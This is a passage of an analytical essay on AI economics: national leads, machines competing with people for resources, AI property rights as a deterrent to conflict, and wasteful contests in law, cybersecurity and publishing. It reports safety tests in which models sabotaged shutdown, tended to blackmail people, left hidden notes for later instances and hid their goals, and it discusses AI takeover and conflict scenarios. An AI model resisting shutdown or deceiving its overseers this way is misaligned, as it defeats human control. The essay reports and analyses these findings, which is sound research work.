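| Development flywheel | 1.21 | 1.47 | 2.17 | 4.7 | 23 |

The ratio in the second row roughly squares every year. If hardware were scarce, it would still square, but about every four and a half years. No real economy could keep squaring its lead for long, and the result depends on Sytsma's assumption that the feedbacks stay equally strong however wide the gap gets. He notes that if copying got easier as the gap grew, the gap would level off in the runaway cases, though it would be very large.

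### What the simulations assume

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations. The leader's head start ranged from three months to two years. About 20% of the runs converged, meaning the lead eventually faded. Between 39% and 62% reached a hundredfold gap in income within 20 years, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. The remaining runs also count as "decisive economic advantages" because the gap was widening, but the term fits them poorly, since the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

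These figures depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for his parameters, so they are not real-world odds. He represents self-improving AI with a positive $\lambda_x$, which means that a lead in technology grows without any help from deployment. He draws $\lambda_x$ evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5% of that range is above zero. Within his other ranges, a positive value always makes the lead diverge, so we can expect 62.5% of the runs to diverge because of how he set up the draw.

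Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) included self-improvement. Its importance is clearer when the runs are separated into groups. The group totals below are the average numbers expected from the draw.

| | Runs, approximately | Reached a hundredfold gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With self-improvement | 2,500 | 1,942 | 78% |
| Without self-improvement | 1,500 | 82 | 5% |

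More than half of the runs without self-improvement converged. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but thought self-improvement had a 20% chance of happening would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20% instead of 50%. Most of the headline result therefore depends on whether self-improvement happens, which is an input to the simulations.

The top of the range is also partly guesswork. Sytsma starts from an estimate that progress in AI software has been equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, and supposes that automated research would make this four times faster. He then assumes that half of the progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after others copy it. If only a tenth remained, the same calculation would give a maximum of about 0.2. He says there are no data for $\beta$ and $\rho$, so he lets them range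 from 0 to 1.

The model still shows that a lead can become permanent without an explosion in AI's intelligence. In 80 of the 82 exceptions in the model, the leader pulled away by reinvesting its income in hardware, even though its technology constantly leaked to the follower. Only two relied on the flywheel alone, because fast deployment soon runs into a shortage of chips.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The tougher of his two policies restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows the growth of its hardware. The strong version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 12% of the runs with self-improvement and 93% of those without it, though there were only about eighty runs without it. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. It is hard to picture a country with a fifth of its rival's income controlling that rival's supply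 of chips. Recent export controls work in the opposite direction, with the United States, which is ahead, restricting sales to China.

### Falling behind while getting richer

Sytsma's model contains only the ratio between the two countries' incomes, so a hundredfold gap doesn't show whether the follower has become richer or poorer. Suppose both countries start at 100. If the follower grows by 2% a year for 20 years, it ends at 149, and a leader a hundred times richer ends at 14,900. If the follower shrinks by 2% a year instead, it ends at 67 and the leader at 6,700. These outcomes are the same in the model, although the first is a Pareto improvement and the second leaves the follower a third poorer. Sytsma says that his report is not an analysis of welfare.

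He also leaves out trade in goods and services, which is the most obvious way for a follower to gain. If a follower spends a fifth of its income on imports made with AI and their price halves, its income buys about 11% more, even if it never learns to make them. A country's average real income can rise this way while its main export industry collapses, as Indian cotton spinning did.

A much richer neighbour can also make some things more expensive. If the leader wants copper or farmland for its data centres and has a hundred times the income, it can outbid everyone else. Followers that own copper mines will benefit, but those that import copper could afford less of what they need most, even though manufactured goods are almost free. The model leaves out trade, so it can't be used to tell which effect would be larger.

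### When relative position matters anyway

People who care only about their own standard of living can ignore how much larger the leader's economy is, as long as the leader leaves them alone. But if the leader produced a hundred times as much as the follower, it could spend 3% of its output on its armed forces and have a military budget three times the size of the follower's whole economy.

A much richer country cannot always impose its will on a poorer one. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth of the size of America's, but its nuclear weapons have been enough to deter an invasion. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the more alarming view that advanced AI would remove this protection. Its supporters expect the first country with superintelligence to develop missile defences, cyberweapons and drone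 swarms that could cheaply disable a rival's forces, perhaps including its nuclear forces. They think that country could then stop every other AI programme by threat alone. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is more sceptical. It says that a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth and power at a reasonable cost, and that this might sometimes fail.

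Even a leader that does not want to coerce anyone cannot easily prove that it never will. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and James Fearon's work in the 1990s made it a standard explanation of why wars happen when both sides would prefer a deal.

Suppose a rising country and a declining one dispute a territory that yields $10 billion a year for 20 years. Today each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each side $30 billion. From next year the rising country would be certain to win. If the declining country attacks now, it can expect $70 billion, which is half of the territory's $200 billion total yield minus the cost of the war. If it waits, it can get at most this year's $10 billion, because next year its rival can take the territory even if it has promised to share it. So the declining country attacks, and each side expects $70 billion, when an even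 split without a war would have given each $100 billion.

Growth from AI would make the leader's promises easier to keep. A country with a hundred times its rival's income could satisfy the rival with a small share of that income. But nothing forces the leader to pay, and a rival that doubts it will pay has the same reason to strike early. Sytsma's finding that intervention works best before the gap is wide strengthens that reason. Wright's fear that whichever government is slightly behind will attack rests on the same logic.

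Governments' beliefs about first-mover advantage can therefore be dangerous whether or not they are true. In exercises that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*, participants who expected AGI to favour the first mover recommended a more aggressive American response, one that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) regard an all-out race driven by such expectations as a serious security risk for the United States itself. They propose making AI infrastructure more resilient, much as each superpower made its forces able to survive a first strike during the Cold War. CNAS recommends that the United States open diplomatic channels with China about AI and hold an exercise to test when America might intervene to stop China from building AGI, though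 such an exercise is unlikely to reassure Chinese planners.

A leading country could make its promises more credible by staying dependent on others. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. If the United States could not make chips without Dutch machines, it would have good reason to keep its promises to the Netherlands. They add that some agreements to share power are feasible only before AI research takes off, because afterwards the leader has less need to agree. Their arrangement would do little to reassure China, which is outside it and is the country most likely to fear an American lead.

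### How quickly leads have spread so far

Followers in AI have stayed close to the leaders. Much of the evidence concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured an open model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for the best open model overall, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in 2026. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by a longer average of seven months, with a range from four to fourteen.

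These figures depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, because developers can train on material that resembles a public test, deliberately or not. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months for earlier models. A joint test by the two bodies then found that the next leading Chinese model, Kimi K3, performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks.

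None of this suggests that the leader is pulling away, but the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. If AI systems become ten times more capable each year, on any chosen scale, a follower four months behind has a bit less than half the leader's capability. If progress sped up to a thousandfold a year, the same four months would leave it with a tenth. The record shows that followers can keep up with the present speed of progress by copying, but Davidson's argument is about what happens when that speed changes.

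Technology can also spread from the country behind to the country ahead. The best open-weight model is Chinese, and American firms can download it. Those that do gain from trade, and the competition limits what American developers can charge. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. How far AI spreads is partly a political choice, and Washington could still impose a ban.

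Chips spread much less easily than models. A country can download a model in an afternoon and still lack the chips to run millions of copies. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A few companies are only a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China, but a shortage of computing power matters in Sytsma's model, where nearly all the runaway leads without self-improvement came from hardware.

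All these lags may be underestimates, because Raschka and others can date a closed model only from its release. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, a rival that matches it three months after release is nine months behind. A company that never released its best models would also prevent rivals from training their own models on those models' answers, which is one way they catch up. But it would give up the income from selling access, and with several companies competing for the same customers, each has a strong reason to sell.

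## The view that autonomous AI agents will compete with people for resources

If one country outgrows all the others, its people still own what it produces. In the models where wages collapse, the machines' income goes to whoever owns them. Both arguments concern how people divide the gains from AI among themselves, and both depend on the assumption that people receive all of those gains.

A delivery van needs fuel, tyres and a garage, and its owner pays for them only while the van earns more than it costs. An AI agent could run the whole delivery business, renting the vans, collecting the payments and spending the profit on computing power for more copies of itself, which would leave its owner with less or nothing. Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* that economists have mostly studied AI as a tool. But developers are trying to build agents that can take an instruction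 such as turning $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website and work out how to carry it out, which requires making deals and spending money.

### What machines use and what they leave

The main economic model of this competition, in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018), treats people and machines alike. It assumes that both supply work, that both use resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and that the numbers of each rise or fall with what they receive. Economists normally count a worker's food as consumption and spending on a server as investment, but Korinek drops this distinction, since a machine in his model can use up resources without being conscious.

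Describing investment as resources absorbed by machines can mislead. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) counts American investment in 2018, about 18% of national output, in this way. But that figure includes new houses, and firms made most of the other investments because they expected to profit from them. Machines leave people with fewer resources only when they use more than they add.

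A small example shows when that happens. A village produces 1 unit of output a year on a fixed amount of land, and one machine can do as much work as all the villagers together. With $N$ machines, output is $(1+N)^{0.7}$. Each machine uses 0.35 units a year for electricity and repairs, so the villagers are left with

$$(1+N)^{0.7} - 0.35N$$

| Machines | Output | Upkeep | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
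| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 1.05 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 5.01 | 3.15 | 1.86 |
| 20 | 8.42 | 7.00 | 1.42 |
| 25 | 9.78 | 8.75 | 1.03 |
| 35 | 12.29 | 12.25 | 0.04 |

The first machine adds 0.62 to output and uses 0.35, so the villagers gain. Because the land is fixed, each additional machine adds less than the one before, and the tenth adds slightly less than it uses. With 25 machines the villagers are nearly back where they started, and with 35 they have almost nothing, although output is twelve times as high as it was without machines.

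If each machine used 0.8 units instead, even the first would take more than it added to output, leaving less for the villagers, and four machines would need more than the entire output. Korinek shows this contrast as a frontier of the possible combinations of people and machines. Machines that produce little relative to their upkeep compete with people from the start, while more productive ones are "symbiotic" with people up to a certain number and compete with them beyond it.

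With nine machines, the villagers get about 0.35 for their own work and 1.5 in rent from the land, while the machines earn just enough to cover their upkeep, so no human owner would want a tenth. Such machines could be described, in Korinek's phrase, as "emancipated but broke". To multiply further, they would need income besides their wages. If they owned all the land and spent everything on more machines, their number would grow to about 33, and the villagers would have only their wages, which would fall to 0.24.

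Much therefore depends on how machines might come to own things. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) lists legal routes, such as starting with some property or saving more patiently than people do. Suppose a family lives on the 5% return from its wealth, while an agent with a hundredth as much wealth reinvests its own 5% return every year. The agent becomes richer than the family after about 94 years. Korinek also lists routes outside the market, including outwitting people and using force. Computer viruses, for example, already use other people's machines without paying for them.

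In Korinek's model, if machines keep improving, wages and the human population fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds: people keep all the property, AI has no use for the scarce inputs that go into what people consume, or AI needs something that only human workers can provide. A legislature could at least try to secure the first. The other two depend on technology, and the second looks unlikely to hold, since people and data centres both use electricity and land. Korinek also proposes a guaranteed subsistence income, reserving property for people, and trying to steer research towards less threatening technology.

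### A crowded machine economy

Before Korinek, Nick Bostrom described a similar future without a formal model. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, covers the case in which many AI systems coexist and none takes over the world. If machines that can replace people are cheap, regulation is light and property rights are secure, Bostrom expects capital to earn all the income, much as in the models of full automation. People who own no capital would then depend on charity or redistribution.

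Bostrom also worries about redistribution itself. If every new person or AI receives a share from a common pool, those that copy themselves most will collect the most shares, and the population will grow until the shares are tiny. Human families would take generations to do this, but software could do it very quickly. Suppose a government has $10 trillion a year and guarantees $10,000 to every mind, enough for a billion recipients. If a million AI agents qualify and their number doubles every month, they will claim the whole budget within ten months. The problem disappears if whoever makes a copy has to provide for it, or if only human beings qualify.

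Settling space would not help for long. One commenter on the summary argues that the volume anyone can reach grows at most with the cube of time. At that rate, it would grow eightfold between the tenth and twentieth years of expansion, while a population that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold.

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a future economy run by emulations, which are working copies of human brains that run on computers. They also multiply until their wages barely cover the cost of running them. Hanson nevertheless expects people who own land or shares to live well, because the economy grows so fast. Those who own nothing would be in serious trouble. He thinks the emulations would mostly respect human property, since they would rely on the same laws to protect their own.

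That last step is too optimistic as a general rule. Colonial governments protected settlers' property while taking land from the people who already lived there. Because laws can protect one group's property and not another's, people would be safer if AI agents could not easily separate human claims from their own. Such a separation would be harder if people owned shares in the same companies as AI agents than if they relied on a special fund for humans.

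Such an economy would not need people as customers either. Korinek told the Darden School of Business that an economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines" could work.

### How self-copying machines could spread

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) investigates whether ordinary buying and selling could produce machines that leave people with nothing, even though nobody would build such machines deliberately. In the paper's model, the software in each machine divides the machine's output between goods for people and new machines that run the same software. The supply of electricity is fixed, and firms decide how much each machine gets, so people can always unplug one.

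A well-designed machine builds one replacement for itself and uses the rest of its output for consumer goods. Suppose an error creates a machine that builds 1.01 replacements. If buyers understand the software perfectly, they will pay less for such machines. Firms then give them less electricity, and they die out. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the faulty ones get as much electricity as the others and spread.

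Ely and Szentes are most interested in the case between these, where buyers see an imperfect measure of how many new machines each machine has built. They prove that even a very accurate measure is not nearly as good as a perfect one, because with any imperfect measure the only stable outcome is one in which machines build only machines and people consume nothing.

A small fault can spread because the market's response weakens faster than the fault does. Suppose, for illustration, that lower prices reduce a faulty machine's growth by five times the square of its excess. A machine that builds 30% too many copies loses 45% and dies out. One that builds 1% too many loses only 0.05%, so its type still grows by 0.95% per generation. At that rate, it goes from a millionth of all machines to about half of them in roughly 1,500 generations. A type that builds slightly more copies can then spread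 in the same way. This continues until each machine gets only enough electricity to replace itself.

The proof is sound, but it makes the strong assumption that the machines copy their own software onto everything they build and that people cannot rewrite it. A firm that kept a clean copy of the original could reinstall it in every generation, so small errors would never add up. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports on a 2026 paper that distinguishes an "ecosystem", where AI variants compete and spread with little oversight, from a "breeder" scenario. AI development today looks much more like breeding, because companies choose which models to train and release. It will look less like breeding as AI systems do more of the designing and training of their successors and developers check less of that work themselves.

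Hadfield and Koh treat the result as an example of prices failing to guide resources to their best use, and they see a related danger when agents shop on people's behalf. If a million agents make unrelated mistakes about what their users want, the mistakes roughly cancel out and prices still reflect people's wishes. But if the agents all share a bias, perhaps because they run on the same model or because a seller has learned to manipulate it, the bias will distort prices and production.

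### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists reply that even a party that is better at everything gains by trading with a weaker one, a principle called comparative advantage. It depends on what each side gives up to do a job. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary is still better off hiring him, because each hour she spends typing is an hour away from surgery. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith applies the principle to AI, arguing that AI's time may be so valuable in its best uses that people will keep plenty of other work.

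An AI agent that needs a server repaired could direct a robot to do it, but that would use an hour of computing time that could otherwise earn, say, $500. Even if a technician would take a day to do the same repair, the agent gains by hiring the technician for less than $500, and the technician gains if the pay is better than any other offer. This remains true however clever the agent becomes, as long as its computing time stays that valuable.

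Suppose that chips become plentiful and an hour of computing time earns only $20. The agent will then pay at most $20 for the repair. Both sides still gain from the trade, but if food and rent cost $50 a day, the technician cannot live on the payment. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that comparative advantage does not ensure that there are enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or that the jobs pay above any particular level.

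Trade in labour can also fail when people and machines need the same scarce resource. Suppose energy limits AI, and an agent can do a day's repairs with 5 kilowatt-hours while feeding and housing the technician takes 50. Any wage that keeps the technician alive would then take more energy than the agent would save by hiring them. If chips are the limit, the outlook for workers is much better, because people don't need chips to survive. In a recent lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek said that energy or certain rare minerals might hold back growth once labour no longer does, but that none of the candidates stood out. So comparative advantage could support good wages for a while, then stop when a different input became scarce.

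In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett guesses that there is roughly a one-in-three chance of this happening within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within a century. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, public payments or charity. But each of these depends on someone else honouring a claim, and comparative advantage gives no reason to expect that they will. The principle describes what two parties gain if they trade, but doesn't establish whether the stronger one would do better by taking what the weaker one owns.

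### Paying AI not to fight

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, address that gap. They imagine AI systems that plan strategically, have moderate power in the real world and pursue goals that partly conflict with people's. Under current law, such a system is its developer's property, so the developer can delete or retrain it at any time, and has good reason to if a replacement would serve the company better. The system therefore has reason to resist, and people who expect it to resist have reason to strike first. In the table, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is people's.

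| | People leave AI alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI leaves people alone** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This is the same trap as the raiding villages, and both sides end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An agent could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. A court can enforce a deal of that size, and both sides gain from it. A treaty would not be enough, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A legal right not to be deleted would not reliably help either, because it would burden people and give them nothing in return, so an AI system would expect them to withdraw it once that suited them.

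Each deal in their model is worth only 3 to each side, but the deals can go on indefinitely unless one side attacks. After 1,667 deals each side has gained just over 5,000, more than a successful surprise attack would bring. Then, if one side trades peacefully, the other's best response is to do the same.

The calculation does not discount later gains, though people and firms usually value them less than earlier ones. If each deal counts for 1% less than the one before, even an endless series of deals is worth only 300, well short of 5,000. Salib and Goldstein are therefore mistaken when they write that discounting would, in general, just mean that more deals were needed. Trade is the better choice only if the discount is below 0.06% per deal. An agent would discount future deals heavily if it expected its developer to replace it next year, or if it expected to outgrow its need for human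 help.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trust is another difficulty. Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, each side should attack if it expects the other to. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000, a side should choose trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If it is worth 10,000, about 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights would show AI systems that people intend to cooperate.

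Salib and Goldstein also point to evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and most studies find that countries that trade more fight less. But Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other until they went to war in 1914. Their own footnotes include the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of rich merchants and used the money to find more victims, even though this badly damaged the country's trade.

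### Peace on the stronger side's terms

Peace can also leave the weaker side with very little. In Salib and Goldstein's example of a war over resources, each side has an even chance of winning and the fighting destroys 20% of the resources. Each side can expect 40% from war, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. If AI instead had a 95% chance of winning and the war destroyed only 2%, AI could expect about 93% from fighting, so people could keep at most about 7% in any deal it would accept.

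Seven per cent of an enormous economy might still make everyone rich. But the bargain has to survive further changes in power, and promises from a side that is getting stronger are hard to believe, as they are between rival countries. Salib and Goldstein argue that gains from trade protect their scheme from this problem. Those gains mean that fighting would lose each side more, but they don't stop the stronger side from demanding better terms each year. Salib and Goldstein concede that cooperation would break down with an AI so powerful that it could win with trivial losses and had nothing to gain from human work.

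Their proposal also conflicts with Korinek's model, in which people do best when machines own nothing. Korinek does not consider how an agent might react to having no property, and Salib and Goldstein do not calculate how much AI systems would end up owning. In the village example, if the nine machines owned half the land, the villagers would have 1.10 instead of 1.86, which is still more than the 1.00 they had without machines. They remain better off than without machines as long as they keep at least about 43% of the land and the number of machines stays at nine.

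The limit on the number of AI agents matters a great deal, and Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. This could be difficult to enforce, because an agent forbidden to copy itself could still invest in a company that builds other agents, and people would have to decide whether that counted as reproduction. A cap on how much any agent could own might be easier to enforce, but agents would then have less to lose by attacking people.

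All of this applies only if developers have built AI systems with goals of their own. If they could build capable agents that pursued only their assigned tasks, granting property rights would give away resources without improving safety. Salib and Goldstein doubt that anyone yet knows how to build such agents reliably. Their scheme is best seen as a fallback, and adopting it early would be risky because taking property back from an agent that has learned to use it would provoke the conflict they want to avoid.

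Agents may acquire property simply because somebody has to pay when they cause damage. Hadfield and Koh consider a rule that every agent must be registered to a person or firm that is responsible for everything it does. But the law seldom holds people liable for harm they could not have foreseen, and an agent with very general instructions can do a lot that its owner did not foresee. As an alternative, they discuss making the agent a legal person that others can sue, like a company. A court could then award damages only if the agent had assets to seize. Those assets could be small, like a deposit, and a legislature could cap them. Agents would also need a lasting identity, since an agent that could erase its record or return under a new name would have little reason to keep its contracts.

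### How AI models have reacted to limits in tests

Experiments that Hadfield and Koh described in 2025 provide some evidence on how AI systems treat the limits people set. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for turning it off. Anthropic's model Claude showed a tendency to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. In safety tests where Claude expected to lose its memory, it tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself. Salib and Goldstein cite other research in which models concealed their goals and appeared well behaved only while researchers were testing them.

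These experiments show that models sometimes resist human control, but not how often they would do so in ordinary work. This matters for the economic models because Korinek's ways for agents to get resources outside the market require only that they can get past the barriers protecting other people's property. An agent can do this without wanting anything for itself. For example, it can use a stranger's computers to finish a job, and the stranger loses as much as if the agent had wanted the computers for itself.

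The experiments are much weaker evidence that agents are beginning to compete with people for themselves. A model that resists shutdown or leaves notes for its successors is in a sense preserving itself, but neither behaviour brings in money or computing power it could use to copy itself. Hadfield and Koh also caution that there is too little evidence about how even current models behave, and that later models may behave differently. A clearer warning would be an agent that paid for its own computing or hid a running copy of itself when nobody had told it to acquire anything.

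## The view that much AI work will be spent on contests that cancel out

AI agents with no goals of their own can still waste a lot of resources if people set them to work against each other. When both sides in a lawsuit use AI to search every precedent, both make better arguments, but only one can win. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's financial regulator from 2008 to 2013, made this argument in Project Syndicate in February 2025. He thinks a large and probably growing part of economic activity is a struggle for advantage, so AI could raise the effort people put in without raising output or welfare. Lawyers and marketers can already use ordinary chatbots this way, so it wouldn't require self-improving AI or autonomous agents.

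### Farmers, thieves and police

In *Capitalism in the age of robots*, Turner (2018) imagined 100 farmers who become so productive that 50 of them can grow all the food. If the other 50 make washing machines, everyone eats as well as before and has cleaner clothes. If 25 become thieves and 25 become police, nobody is better off, although farming is twice as productive. The national accounts would still record some growth, because they value policing at its cost and generally leave out crime.

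Turner lists lawyers, tax accountants, tax inspectors, brand marketers, many financial traders and political campaigners among the jobs that at least partly involve such contests. He doesn't look down on these jobs, and he puts a significant part of his own career in the same category. Success in such work depends on doing better than the other side. People want only so many shoes, so better machines reduce the hours spent making them. But no amount of legal research is enough if the opponent can do more, and Turner thinks there may be no limit to the computing power lawyers will use.

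Turner's evidence that zero-sum work is growing is weak. In *We're living in the age of the zero-sum economy* (2018), he notes that finance and business services rose from 15% to 18% of American jobs in 20 years, and from 20% to 24% of measured output. But those industries also employ engineers, cleaners and people who process card payments. Turner also uses contests to help explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. Yet Crafts and Woltjer's estimates show that computers did speed up American growth for a time, so contests cannot have absorbed all the gains.

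### A contest for a prize of 100

The economist Gordon Tullock gave the standard model of such contests in 1980. Two firms are in court over a patent worth 100, and each wins in proportion to its effort. If firm A puts in $x$ units of effort, firm B puts in $y$, and each unit costs $c$, then A can expect

$$\frac{100x}{x+y} - cx$$

A keeps adding effort until one more unit would raise its expected winnings by only as much as the unit costs:

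$$\frac{100y}{(x+y)^2} = c$$

B does the same. If the firms are alike, $x = y$ and the equation reduces to $cx = 25$, so each firm spends 25 whatever effort costs. Each wins half the time and nets 25 on average, and together they spend half the value of the prize. If AI cuts the cost of effort from 1 to 0.5 for both, each doubles its effort from 25 units to 50. They still spend 25 each and win half the time, so neither gains.

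If only A has AI, it puts in twice as much effort as B and wins two thirds of the time. Each firm spends about 22, so A nets 44 and B nets 11. The table lists A's net gain first.

| | B without AI | B with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A without AI** | 25, 25 | 11, 44 |
| **A with AI** | 44, 11 | 25, 25 |

Each firm does better with AI whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up where they started. An arms race between countries can have the same structure. If the AI costs 5, both firms still buy it and each nets 20 instead of 25. The seller could charge almost 14 before either firm would prefer not to buy it. High sales of AI therefore don't prove that its customers as a group are better off.

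Whether cheaper effort saves the firms money depends largely on whether extra effort always helps. If the court's page limit stopped each firm at 25 units, halving the cost of effort would cut each firm's spending to 12.5 and raise its net gain to 37.5. Without such a limit, Narayanan, Kapoor and Curl may well be right that AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper.

AI could also increase the waste by attracting more contestants. When $n$ equal rivals compete for a prize of 100, each spends $100(n-1)/n^2$, so ten rivals spend 9 each, or 90 in total. When competing costs less money, smaller prizes also become worth fighting over. Few people would pay a lawyer $2,000 to dispute a $500 repair bill, but if a good legal letter cost a dollar, the customer and the garage might exchange dozens of them.

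### Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity

Turner's list also includes cybercriminals and the experts who defend against them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers use agent software originally meant for testing an organisation's own defences, often with cheap open models. The NCSC found that they were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster, more thoroughly and at lower cost.

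Defenders are using AI to look for the same weaknesses. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published software flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another count put the 2025 total at 48,150. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searches. Microsoft's monthly security release covered about 100 flaws before June and 1,415 in October.

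VulnCheck says that attackers exploit a steady share of published flaws, about 1.4%, so a doubling in published flaws means twice as many exploited ones, roughly 1,400 compared with 670 a year earlier. Researchers at Cisco Talos found a smaller increase. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the American government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%.

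That list is incomplete, however. In November, VulnCheck set up decoy servers running OpenEMR, a health-records program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. Attackers began exploiting newly published flaws within 24 hours, yet *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) notes that the government's list included no OpenEMR flaws. The totals for published flaws are also hard to interpret. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, they have grown partly because more organisations can now register flaws, and the site deliberately does not divide one count by the other. These counts are good evidence that both sides are doing more, but they don't reliably show which side is winning.

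In the contest model, cheaper effort changes the result only if it helps one side more than the other. If defence alone became half as expensive, an attacker would succeed a third of the time and net 11 instead of 25. A criminal who could earn 15 in an honest job would then give up, ending the contest. If attacks alone became half as expensive, an attacker would net 44, and more people would try it.

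Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that a VulnCheck researcher thought in July that AI was still helping people find flaws more than exploit them. David Chismon of the NCSC has since warned that AI will probably help attackers more, at least in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. A hospital can't let an agent experiment on its patient records, whereas an attacker loses little if an agent crashes the target server.

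Defenders have a better chance in the long run. A fix protects everyone who installs it, and a program contains a limited number of flaws, so Talos expects the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code. If a program has 100 flaws and its developers fix 20% of the remaining ones each month, about seven are left after a year. If they also write new code that adds five flaws a month, the total settles at 25 instead, and this doesn't change if AI doubles both the share they fix and the number they add.

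Even so, security is only partly a contest. The NCSC says that good security practice can prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. Many victims could therefore become much safer at modest cost, whatever the attackers do next.

AI also creates work for defenders that helps neither side. VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, 87% of the total for all of 2025. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits, which somebody has to check, are now common whenever a flaw attracts attention.

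### More papers for the same number of moderators

Scientific publishing has a similar problem. Scientists post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive where volunteer moderators check submissions. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that people could once write papers only so fast, and that AI has put that limit in doubt. From 1 October, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month as a stopgap.

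Scientists compete for jobs and grants partly by publishing. A scientist who splits one study into three thin papers looks more productive than a rival who writes one good paper. If the rival does the same, neither has an advantage, and the moderators have six papers to check instead of two. The archive reports an increase in such papers, and Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a small proportion of authors take up far too much of the moderators' time. This can delay good papers by days or weeks, so the contest also harms scientists who stay out of it.

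The cap works like the page limit in the patent case, but authors can get around it. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, and the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would have different co-authors submit their papers. Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, but only about 1% more per day, since October is longer. Submissions had grown by nearly 3% a month on average over the previous two years. The cap may have slowed growth slightly, but one month is too short to tell.

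Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's submission cap ties the pace of science to how much time volunteers have. A researcher with AI can now get from a question to a result in days, and the result is no less real because AI helped. If someone makes four discoveries in a month, the cap delays two of them. This is a good objection, because we can't tell from the number of submissions how many contain new knowledge. The cap probably both saves effort that would go into a contest and holds back useful discoveries. Better tools for checking papers would help more than a permanent cap.

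### By-products and free benefits

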